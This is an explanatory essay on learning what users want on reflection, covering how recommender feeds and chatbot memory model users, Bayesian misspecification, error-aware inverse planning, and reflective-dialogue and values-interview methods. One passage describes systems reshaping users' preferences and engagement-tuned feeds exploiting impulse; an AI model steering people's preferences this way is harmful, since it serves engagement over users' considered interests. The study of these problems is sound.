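# Learning what a user wants on reflection, and how models of users go wrong

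## What a model of a user is, and how it can be stable and wrong

An AI system that serves one person needs a *user model*, which is whatever the system stores or computes about that person to predict or serve what they want. The model may be a list of remembered facts, a column of numbers that nobody reads, or a prediction computed afresh at each request. *Value learning* means inferring what people want from their choices, words or corrections, instead of having a programmer write it down. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) gives the usual motive for it, which is that people are unlikely to produce a good specification of what they want just by thinking hard, and even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results.

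A user model learned from data can become stable and predict a person's behaviour well, yet still differ from what the person would endorse on reflection. More data of the same kind may not help, and in some simple cases it entrenches the wrong model.

### Two user models in daily use

The ranked feed is the older form. Explore, the part of Instagram that recommends photos and videos, works in three stages, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a page last updated in June 2026. Software first fetches up to 1,500 posts related to what the person has engaged with before. A neural network cuts these to 100, and a more complex one ranks those by how likely the person is to engage with them. The user model consists of the predictions behind that ranking, which estimate how likely the person is to view a post for more than five seconds, watch more than 95% of a video, like it, save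 it, follow its author or click "Not Interested". The inputs are mostly records of what the person and other people have done before. All the predictions on Meta's list are about what the person might do in the app, and none is about whether they will later be glad they did it.

A chatbot with memory builds its model of a user largely from words. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's version developed. In April 2024 it was a list of notes, which the chatbot wrote mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". Since April 2025 a background process has also condensed past conversations, and in the 2026 version the user can read and correct a summary of the result. For example, if a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when they ask what to have for lunch (OpenAI, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*).

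The two forms are becoming more alike. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a screen that lists, in plain language, the topics the software has inferred a person likes. The person can ask for more or less of each, so the feed can also learn from what people type. In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini chatbot learn from a user's behaviour by drawing on their email, photos, searches and viewing history.

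### Choosing, saying and standing by

Suppose someone types "fewer celebrity clips" into Instagram's new screen, then spends a month watching every celebrity clip to the end. The system now has conflicting evidence about what they want, and neither Instagram's announcement nor Meta's page explains how the ranking weighs a typed request against viewing history.

The viewing is the person's *choice*, and a *self-description* is what they say about their own preferences or values. A well-meaning system would want to learn the person's *reflective preference*, which is what they would stand by after considering the matter with relevant information and without pressure. Standing by it is called *reflective endorsement*. No log contains a reflective preference. Choices and self-descriptions are evidence of it, but either can mislead.

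Harry Frankfurt's 1971 distinction between desires and desires about desires helps describe the gap between what people choose and what they stand by. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a teaching handout by Sider, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire. A person's *will* is the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. If the addict takes the drug anyway, an observer who recorded only that choice would miss both the desire to abstain and the wish to act on it. A model built from choices would leave out much less about what Frankfurt calls a "wanton", a creature with no view about which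 of its desires should move it.

Reflective preferences and second-order desires overlap but differ. Embarrassment in front of friends may be a person's only reason for wanting to be someone who reads long articles, and they might drop that wish after an hour of honest thought. People also do not always choose the loftier desire on reflection. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer interviewed in the Hindustan Times article *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, had told a chatbot that he was trying to lose weight. When he asked it for restaurants on a trip, it brought up his diet, which he had not planned to follow while travelling. The stored statement was true, but a system that applied it everywhere was still wrong about what he wanted.

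What a user wants on reflection may also not be a single thing. In the discussion under Shah's post, one commenter identifies strongly with his reflective life goals and hardly at all with the goals an observer would infer from his behaviour, such as comfort or the esteem of others. Another replies that even reflective goals might depend on which convincing moral argument a person happens to hear. The first commenter hopes that the order in which someone hears such arguments rarely matters much, but neither has data. The worry is probably small for preferences about clips and articles, but it may not be for a person's deepest commitments.

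### The rule that links wants to choices

A system that sees only choices must assume how they arise before it can infer anything from them. This assumption is the *choice model*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a behavioural model. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a *reward function*, a numerical score for outcomes, from what an agent does. Most algorithms assume what Skalse and Abate describe as noisy optimality, meaning that people tend towards the better option, with some randomness. If the model assumed that people always take the option they prefer, one evening of inconsistent choices would refute every account of the person.

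For a choice between two options, *a* and *b*, the standard version is

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(*a*) − u(*b*))))

where u(*a*) is a number for how much the person wants *a*, and exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the two numbers matters. With no gap, the person picks each option half the time. A gap of 1 in favour of *a* gives 73% for *a*, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. So people make more "mistakes" when the options are close and few when one is much better, which is sensible enough as a first approximation.

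A learning system uses the formula in reverse to infer the gap from a person's choices. If someone picks *a* seven times in ten, the inferred gap is about 0.85 in favour of *a*. The formula defines what a person wants more as whatever they choose more often, so it cannot represent someone who wants *b* more but picks *a* most of the time.

Skalse and Abate point out that the rule matters less when the aim is to imitate a person's behaviour, because the inferred preferences then only have to help with the imitation, than when the aim is to find out what the person wants, which requires them to match the real ones. They add that no realistic choice model will ever be free of error, since giving a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science.

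### A reader, two accounts and twenty evenings

For example, a reader whose app offers short clips and long articles might pick the clips on 7 evenings out of 10. On reflection, such as when looking back over the week's history, the same reader would prefer the articles.

The system compares two hypotheses about this reader. Under "wants clips", the reader chooses clips with probability 0.8 on any evening. Under "wants articles", that probability is 0.3, because a reader who wants articles still sometimes chooses a clip. The system starts with even odds and updates them after each evening by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities of the reader's choice under the two hypotheses. An evening of clips multiplies the odds for "wants clips" by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. An evening of articles multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, which is the same as dividing by 3.5.

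After ten evenings, seven of clips and three of articles, the clips have multiplied the odds of "wants clips" by about 959 and the articles have divided them by about 43, which leaves them at 22 to 1. Another ten evenings in the same proportion bring the odds to 500 to 1, and ten more to about 11,000 to 1.

The arithmetic is correct and the evidence is accurate, but the accounts the system can consider do not include the true one, which is that this reader wants articles and still reaches for clips on most evenings. Statisticians call this *misspecification*. Bayes' rule can only move probability between the two accounts the system starts with, so evidence against one always counts in favour of the other.

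Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is incorrect, under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to a particular set of candidates as data accumulate. That set depends on the model, the starting beliefs and the real source of the data. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate the result as saying that the candidates that remain are the ones closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over what really happens of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the candidate's probability. For the reader, whose true rate of clips is 0.7, the divergence is about 0.03 for "wants clips" and 0.34 for "wants articles". The logarithm of the odds grows each evening by the difference, 0.31, on average, which is why the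 odds climb so steadily.

Belief therefore settles on whichever available account predicts the reader's behaviour least badly. "Wants articles" is right about what the reader would stand by, but belief settles on the other account because it better predicts what the reader will tap.

A longer list of accounts is not a cure in itself. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a corresponding result for models far too rich for any finite list of parameters to describe: if the truth is missing, belief gathers around whatever lies nearest to it. And suppose the system could fit the gap in the formula freely instead of choosing between two fixed accounts. It would arrive at 0.85 in favour of clips and predict the reader's rate of 0.7 exactly. A test of *held-out accuracy*, which measures how often a model predicts choices it was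 not fitted to, would find nothing to improve. The model would still have the reader's reflective preference upside down. (An account that includes impulse could predict the same 0.7, and then the choices alone could not tell the two apart.)

Bervoets and colleagues illustrate the same point, though that was not their purpose. They study a learner who underreacts, moving only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer after each observation, in steps that shrink as observations accumulate. The learner's forecasts approach those of the best *mixture* of the candidates, which can predict better than the best single candidate. Under their theorem, belief about the reader settles at 80% for "wants clips" and 20% for "wants articles", because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. That forecast is perfect, although both accounts are false. They note that perfect prediction does not imply that the learner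 has identified the truth.

Under Berk's result, belief need not converge if the surviving set contains more than one candidate. If a reader picked clips on exactly half of all evenings and the system had only accounts that predict 0.3 and 0.7, the odds between them would wander back and forth forever. That instability would at least give someone a reason to investigate the user model, whereas steady odds of 500 to 1 would not.

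### Three ways of coming apart

The calculation assumes that the reader stays the same while the system learns, but real people change. A mismatch between the model and the person can arise in three ways, which need different remedies.

The model may have been *wrong from the start*. The clip reader is one example, and Google staff have published others. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) imagines a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he actually goes there because he loves his son. As with the clip reader, the evidence is accurate but the explanation is wrong. More photos of the golf course would strengthen the error, while a different kind of evidence, or another explanation for the system to consider, would help correct it. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a user who bought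 heavy-metal tickets as a birthday present for his brother, from which the model may infer that the buyer likes heavy metal. It also reports what the team calls "tunnel vision", in which the model applies a correct inference where it isn't relevant. For example, a fan of coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee.

A model can also be wrong because *the person changed*. The system then has a *stale model*, one that was right once and that nobody revised. The Hindustan Times article describes someone who tells a chatbot about training for a marathon, then tears a knee ligament and never mentions it. Months later, the meal plans still suit a runner. OpenAI concedes that saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant. Even a system that watches every choice can lag badly if it gives old evidence the same weight as new. Suppose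 the clip reader really did want clips for the first hundred evenings, then came to want articles and began picking them on seven evenings of ten. When the change comes, the odds for "wants clips" stand at about thirty trillion to one, and it takes about 53 more evenings to bring them back to even. Giving old evidence less weight would shorten the delay, but it would not help with the golfer's father, whose photos would be just as misleading if he had taken them all last week.

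Finally, *the system may have changed the person*. This is *preference influence*, a change in someone's preferences caused by the system that is learning them. An app that models a reader as wanting clips will offer more clips. Over a year, the reader may lose patience for long articles and eventually stop wanting that patience. By then the model is accurate, and better tracking would only confirm it. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter quoted in the Hindustan Times article, sees a similar risk in chatbots. She argues that they build a story about who a person is from stored facts and feed it back as though it were fact, which can make the person's own story about themselves "sound more real". Someone who once mentioned feeling anxious may keep hearing about it after the anxiety has passed. This is an expert's account of a mechanism, and the article gives no data on how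 often it happens or how strong it is.

The three cases can look alike to the system, since in each the log may show a person who keeps choosing much as the model predicts. Researchers disagree about what a system should do when it may not be able to detect the problem from its own records, and their proposals fall into five broad views. The first keeps choices as the main evidence and improves the choice model to account for impulse, habit and error. The second would have systems ask people what they want, and help them think about it before they answer. The third, which is more ambitious, would have systems model what the person would want if better informed, and serve that. The fourth starts from the fact that systems partly shape the preferences they learn, and treats that influence as the thing to control. The fifth would keep the system uncertain about what the person wants, so that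 it always has a reason to accept correction.

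## Inferring preferences from choices with a model of human error

People usually allow for flaws in each other's behaviour when they infer preferences from it. If someone smokes daily, regrets it and wishes to quit, friends don't conclude that the person simply values smoking. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use this example to illustrate how a system could predict behaviour well and still miss what the person values. They still treat choices as evidence of preferences, but interpret them using a model of human error.

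There is a good case for this approach because choices are plentiful, careful answers to questions are scarce, and human errors follow patterns. People overweight whatever is immediate, act on false beliefs and overlook options. The noisy-choice formula treats every lapse as random, so it counts a lapse that recurs every evening as a preference. A system that models these patterns can look for them in the user's choices and correct for them.

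### Donuts and the long way round

Evans and colleagues simulate a person walking across a grid to find lunch at a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop or one of two branches of a Donut Store. The person discounts the future *hyperbolically*: a reward at delay *d* is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its face value, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. If both rewards are thirty days further off, the person prefers the $110, which is now worth $3.44 against $3.23 for the $100. So the person plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

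Each restaurant gives a reward on arrival and a second reward one step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting but disappointing afterwards. Suppose donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −6 afterwards, while the cafe is worth 4 both times. The cafe has the higher total, 8 to 4. With *k* = 1, its discounted value is also slightly higher, 0.76 to 0.68, for someone six steps from the donuts and nine from the cafe. Five steps later, when the Donut Store is one step away, the donuts have the higher discounted value, 3.0 to 1.5.

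Alice, one of the paper's two characters, takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a Donut Store, and she goes into the store. She is *naive* because she expects her later self to weigh things as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*. She foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

To infer preferences, the system uses this model to calculate how probable the observed walk would be for many possible people. These people differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how impatient they are, how randomly they act, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The system then updates by Bayes' rule, so it learns about preferences, beliefs and impatience together. If Alice is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, or she would not have set out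 for it, but not much more, or she would have kept walking. The main alternative explanation for her walk is that she acts very randomly.

Another scenario shows how this differs from counting. The same agent eats lunch three times, twice at the Donut Store and once at the cafe, which it reaches by Beth's detour. A model that assumes no time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The fuller model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe, and a higher one if its prior gives less weight to high noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% (reported interval 47% to 61%) inferred a preference for the cafe. That result is compatible with an even split, but if people simply counted meals, nearly all of them would have said donuts.

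Agreement with human judges is a fairly weak test, since the judges were onlookers guessing about a simulated character and could share the model's mistakes. The paper lists finding a better standard among its priorities. The judges' explanations also depended heavily on context. One group of 120, who had already seen the agent head for the cafe twice, gave their highest ratings to explanations about temptation. Another 71 people, who had no such history and did not know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate, more often offered ordinary explanations, such as that Alice did not know about the nearer Donut Store or simply liked the other branch better. The model's three most likely explanations were the same as this second group's.

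### A third account of the reader

The clip reader's system had two accounts, "wants clips" and "wants articles", and neither was true. Suppose it also considers a third, "wants articles but picks clips on impulse 70% of the time". Each evening of clips multiplies the odds of this impulse account against "wants clips" by 0.7/0.8, and each evening of articles multiplies them by 0.3/0.2. Starting from even odds, seven evenings of clips and three of articles bring the odds to about 1.3 to 1 in favor of the impulse account. After a hundred evenings in the same proportion, they are about 17 to 1.

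With the true account on the list, the system now favors it over the wrong one, but the evidence builds slowly. The two leading accounts predict clips at rates of 0.7 and 0.8, so a single evening does little to distinguish them. Reaching odds of 500 to 1 for the true account takes about 220 evenings, whereas the system reached the same odds for the wrong account in twenty evenings when the true one was missing.

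If a "wants clips" account also predicted 0.7, observing more choices would never distinguish it from the impulse account. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity in general.

A system can break the tie if it assumes something about how impulse works. Suppose the app lets the reader choose in the morning what it will open in the evening, and temptation has little effect that far ahead. The impulse account then predicts that the reader will choose clips on only 30% of mornings, while "wants clips" still predicts 80%. If the reader picks articles on four mornings out of five, the odds for the impulse account rise by a factor of about 56, more than they did over a hundred ordinary evenings. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic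 Discrete Choice Models* (2025), empirical work in economics has similarly taken demand for commitment devices as a sign that people foresee their own reversals.

The assumption could be wrong. Some people choose in the morning what they would like to be seen choosing, and are happy with their clips at night. Their morning choices would look the same as those of people for whom the assumption holds.

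### Chips, salad and the length of a session

Similar problems arise on a platform that measures only how long people stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who notices an empty bowl. Refilling the bowl is probably kind if it held salad, but if it held potato chips, the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. The paper assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so that profit cannot explain what goes wrong.

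In their model, each user combines an impulsive self and a long-run self, and views items one after another. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the "moreishness" of the content, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without giving the long-run self a say.
- *q*, the span, is the chance after each item that the long-run self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the long-run self while that interest lasts.
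- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

A session has two phases. In the first, the long-run self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second, the long-run self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W*. Adding the phases gives

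average session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the long-run self = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers its value. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| The feed | *p* | *q* | Average session, in items | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
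| At the user's limit | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Longer-lasting interest, no impulse | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds produce the same average session length, but one is worth nothing to the long-run self and the other is worth 10. A platform that tunes its feed for session length could end up with either. If it makes the feed moreish even slightly beyond the user's limit, the long-run self, which decides whether to open the app, expects a loss and stays away. Engagement would rise steadily and then drop to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who quit "cold turkey".

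In this model, some moreishness can leave the user better off, up to a point, if more gripping items are also more valuable. Engagement can also mislead for reasons other than impulse. For example, someone might spend an hour on a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

The platform needs other signals to tell the two kinds of feed apart. It could ask people how long they would have liked to stay. If they wanted five items and viewed ten, then *p*/(1 − *p*) is 5 and *p* is 5/6. It could also compare satisfaction with session length. As sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if moreishness exceeds span and rises if span exceeds moreishness. The number of visitors helps too, because longer sessions among fewer people suggest that some users have decided the app is not worth opening.

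Design changes can serve as experiments. A suggested break gives the long-run self a chance to leave, so if many people leave right after one, impulse was probably keeping them there. Autoplay reduces that chance, so if it raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that such conclusions rest on a designer's intuition about what each feature does, and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

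The model also assumes that the long-run self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones and that the impulsive self is an obstacle to them. That is a reasonable starting point for choices about potato chips, but no amount of session data could confirm it. Someone whose long-run self plans to spend every evening on self-improvement might, on reflection, be glad of the hours they wasted.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, apply a similar idea to which item a person picks, and let the strength of temptation differ from person to person. Each item has an enrichment value and a temptation value for each user. The user's choices and ratings each follow a weighted average of the two values, with more weight on enrichment in the ratings. Suppose that for the clip reader a clip has enrichment 2 and temptation 8, and an article has the reverse. If enrichment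 gets a weight of 0.3 in choices and 0.7 in ratings, the clip scores 6.2 and the article 3.8 for choices, and the scores are reversed for ratings. The reader therefore picks the clip but rates the article higher, and the system can infer from this disagreement that temptation affected the choice.

This approach depends on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate than when they choose. Anwar and colleagues assume this for every user, arguing that rating takes more deliberation, and cite an experiment on Twitter that measured a gap between engagement and stated preference. In simulations and on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, their recommender did better than one that treated choices as preferences and one that recommended the most enriching items. The comparison with the most enriching items matters because people often ignore what is good for them. For example, one of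 the three authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and later saw it on a 15-hour flight.

### When errors help, and when they mislead

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a person with a known bias can reveal more about their preferences than a fully rational person can.

In one of their examples, a simulated driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so watching them reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges as usual. Identifying the driver's preferences with certainty from the four possible sets would take about 1.39 nats of information. Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead provided 0.004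 nats, and watching the one who planned three steps ahead provided 0.70.

Random noise can help in the same way. Someone who always takes the better of two options reveals which one they prefer but not by how much. Under the noisy-choice formula, the rate of mistakes also shows how strong the preference is.

Chan and colleagues also simulated people with a range of biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random decision problems. When the bias was known, at least one strength of every type made inference better than it was for a rational person, except for the type modelled on how people perceive gains and losses. Many other strengths, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse.

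The benefit also disappears if the system has the wrong model. When the simulated people had systematic biases and the system assumed their errors were random, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its starting beliefs. In one case, a short-sighted walker heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A system that assumes only random errors infers that the larger reward cannot be worth much more to them.

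The error model may not have to be exact. In many of the simulations, a system that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed random noise, and mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did limited harm. This is probably the best evidence for the whole approach, though all of it comes from simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that they could not have checked the answers with real people, because nobody has independent access to a person's true preferences. They also mention that an earlier attempt to learn people's biases, which Dragan co-authored, brought very little benefit.

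A system can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A system that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A system could make the same mistake about the clip reader if the articles were below the first screen and the reader never scrolled down.

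Some mistakes about which options a person had do no harm on average. If the person would have made the same choice from the real options as from the ones the system assumes, and the system is equally likely to err in either direction, the gains and losses cancel. The mistake is dangerous when the best option is one the system wrongly assumes the person could have chosen. At worst, the person's actual choice ranks last among the assumed options by their true preferences, and the system infers the opposite of those preferences.

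### Learning one person's errors

People differ in their weaknesses, so a general model of human error may fit a particular user badly. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer what an individual driver tends to overlook. Their simulated drivers plan with a simplified picture of the road that omits some objects. A driver who habitually ignores ice plans a route across it and may slide into a parked car.

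A standard method that assumes full attention can explain this only as a liking for ice or erratic driving. Banerjee and colleagues let the method include a bonus for driving over ice, but it still could not reproduce the behaviour. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first, mostly avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal.

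Their own method was tested on 1,000 simulated drivers, and it recovered their habits about ice and traffic cones well.

The method did less well on parked cars, because hitting one is bad enough that even a careless driver pays attention to them. In a more realistic simulator, with traffic scenes recorded on real roads, about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough. But the method infers only the driver's biases and needs the goals to be known already, whereas a system that serves a user has to infer both. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested it on human drivers.

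Economists have tried to recover impatience and preferences together. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* separates ordinary discounting from an extra pull towards the present. This requires restrictions on what can affect the person's utility, and even then several combinations of discounting and present bias may fit the same choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a related method for attention, which treats gathering information as costly and estimates that cost together with the person's preferences.

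A user may also choose badly because they do not yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. They prove that what a system can learn from such a person depends on how the person learns. If the system can assume only that the viewer's choices become, on average, as good as always picking the best genre, it can identify the favourite. It is not guaranteed to learn how the others compare, because a viewer who settles on thrillers stops providing evidence about comedies and westerns. If the viewer instead keeps choosing with some randomness, as the noisy-choice formula describes, the system can eventually learn how much they like each genre.

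## Asking people and helping them reflect

Most people have no settled preferences in a situation that is new to them, so their choices can't reveal any. Someone who has not yet discovered thrillers, for example, has no settled taste for them. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a tool for revising a language model's drafts, draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people often form a preference on the spot from the options and trade-offs in front of them. Someone writing to their landlord may not know that they want a less deferential letter until they see a control for deference on the screen.

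The main argument for the second view, which relies on asking, is that a log of past choices cannot contain a preference the person has yet to form, and a quick choice may record only a first reaction. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) cites research on consumers and on deliberative polls in which people who had to think about their reasons gave clearer and more considered preferences.

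Asking can also be fast. Observing the clip reader's evening choices was a slow way to tell impulse from a real liking for clips. If the reader says "I meant to read, but I was tired", that one sentence may largely settle the question.

An answer can also include a reason, which a ranking of options leaves out. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The choices look the same whether the person is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. The reason matters if an assistant is advising them on a job offer abroad, because someone who works long hours to please their parents may welcome the distance.

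### Teaching a program what respect means

Blair and colleagues tried this approach in a small simulated world. Four agents share a 6 × 6 grid containing apples and garbage, and each owns a quarter of it as an orchard. A participant watches recordings of one agent, which earns rewards for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage, and teaches the system what counts as respectful behavior for that agent. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, in more detail.

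The software sorts more than a thousand recordings into clusters of similar behaviour. It shows the participant the most typical recording from each cluster, so a handful of examples covers a wide range of behaviour. For each one, the participant says in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful, and why.

A language model then reads these explanations alongside a text map of each recording, guesses which features the participant is relying on, and suggests others. For example, it might guess that the participant cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggest also considering whether the agent picks up garbage or takes other agents' apples. The participant replies to both the guess and the suggestions. Participants whose views have changed can explain the first recordings again.

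Next, the system looks for cases it cannot yet judge. For each recording in a second pool, the language model gives a probability *p* that the participant would call it respectful and a probability *q* for disrespectful. The uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*p* − *q*|

A recording with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an uncertainty of 0.02, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.90. The participant explains the most uncertain recording, the system adds the explanation to the conversation, and the process repeats until no recording's uncertainty is above a chosen threshold. To save time, Blair and colleagues allowed only one round of explanation and one of revision in the experiments.

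The conversation transcript then serves as the participant's reward function. To score new behaviour, the language model reads a description of the grid, the whole transcript and a map of the new recording. The score is 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise. This requires no further training, and the participant can read everything the model reads, but can't tell which sentence decided the score. Because the model labels whole recordings, it can apply rules about order, such as that the agent should collect garbage before picking apples.

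### What the two studies measured

The first study had 21 participants, all recruited at the University of Waterloo. After a dialogue of about 16 minutes, each labelled 50 recordings as respectful or not. The second study had nine participants and used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and either choice harms someone.

Blair and colleagues compared their method with a similar one that used people's explanations of examples but left out the reflective dialogue. They also trained ordinary neural networks on 30 of each person's 50 labels. They tested every method on the other 20.

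| Method | Respect, 21 people | Car dilemmas, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column gives balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%. The second gives ordinary accuracy. The networks in the second column took a prepared list of each dilemma's features as input. With images as input instead, the individual version's accuracy fell to 67%.

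The gain from reflection was therefore 9 percentage points in the first study (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27). The dialogue used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second.

How well the dialogue compared with the networks depended on how much people agreed. Participants used twelve features between them to judge respect. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, three considered seven features each, and only one pair used the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels, 630 examples in all, did no better than chance. People agreed more about the car, and there the networks with 30 labels per person did much better than the dialogue.

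Even in the first study, the dialogue method was wrong on nearly a third of cases. It used language models that are now old, and current models would probably do better both with and without the reflection. It is hard to guess whether the gap between the two would grow or shrink.

These tests used the participants' own labels, given straight after the dialogue, as the correct answers. The accuracy figures therefore measure consistency, or how well a conversation predicts what the same person says a few minutes later. They would measure reflective preferences only if the labels were considered judgements. In the first study, participants labelled 50 recordings in under 14 minutes on average, or about 16 seconds each, including looking at the recording.

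The comparison has another weakness. According to the 2024 version, the non-reflective method used the same participant's explanations from before the reflection began. Suppose someone cares only about trespassing at first, but decides that garbage matters too after the system mentions it. Their labels will follow the new rule, which appears only in the full conversation. The reflective method will score higher whether or not the person would still stand by the new rule next month.

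The second study suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Only one of its nine participants revised their explanations, compared with seven of the 21 in the first study, yet the dialogue still helped. Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps people communicate views they already hold. That seems plausible to me, but the study had only nine participants and the estimate has a very wide interval.

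### Asking for the reasons behind a value

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed an interview to ask people what lies behind their judgements. They aimed to guide chatbots that serve everyone, but the process starts with one person at a time.

They define a value as a set of criteria that a person attends to when choosing and that matter for more than practical reasons. When choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, you need one that is open, and you may want one that allows intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value in this sense. The definition also distinguishes people who mean different things by the same word. One person who values honesty may look for doubts about their own claims, while another may look for phrases that a listener could misunderstand.

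Participants chose one of three contentious questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, such as how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply. GPT-4 then interviewed them. If they answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it and what that person would pay attention to. GPT-4 used their answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of criteria, and participants could edit the card.

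In the next stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. For example, a parent who wants to instil discipline might realise that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better route to it. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second for that context. The values and links form a *moral graph*. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method first developed for web pages, which gives a value more credit for being judged wiser than values that were themselves judged wiser than others.

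The researchers tested the process on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants reached a values card. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values and 100 links between them. The judgements about which values were wiser formed only one small cycle. In a follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented.

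The stories come closer to reflective endorsement than the labels in Blair's studies, because people judge a change of mind together with the reasons for it. But GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like progress. A persuasive story about a parent who moves from curiosity to discipline might have won a majority too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and say more work is needed to find out how much a convincing story can sway people.

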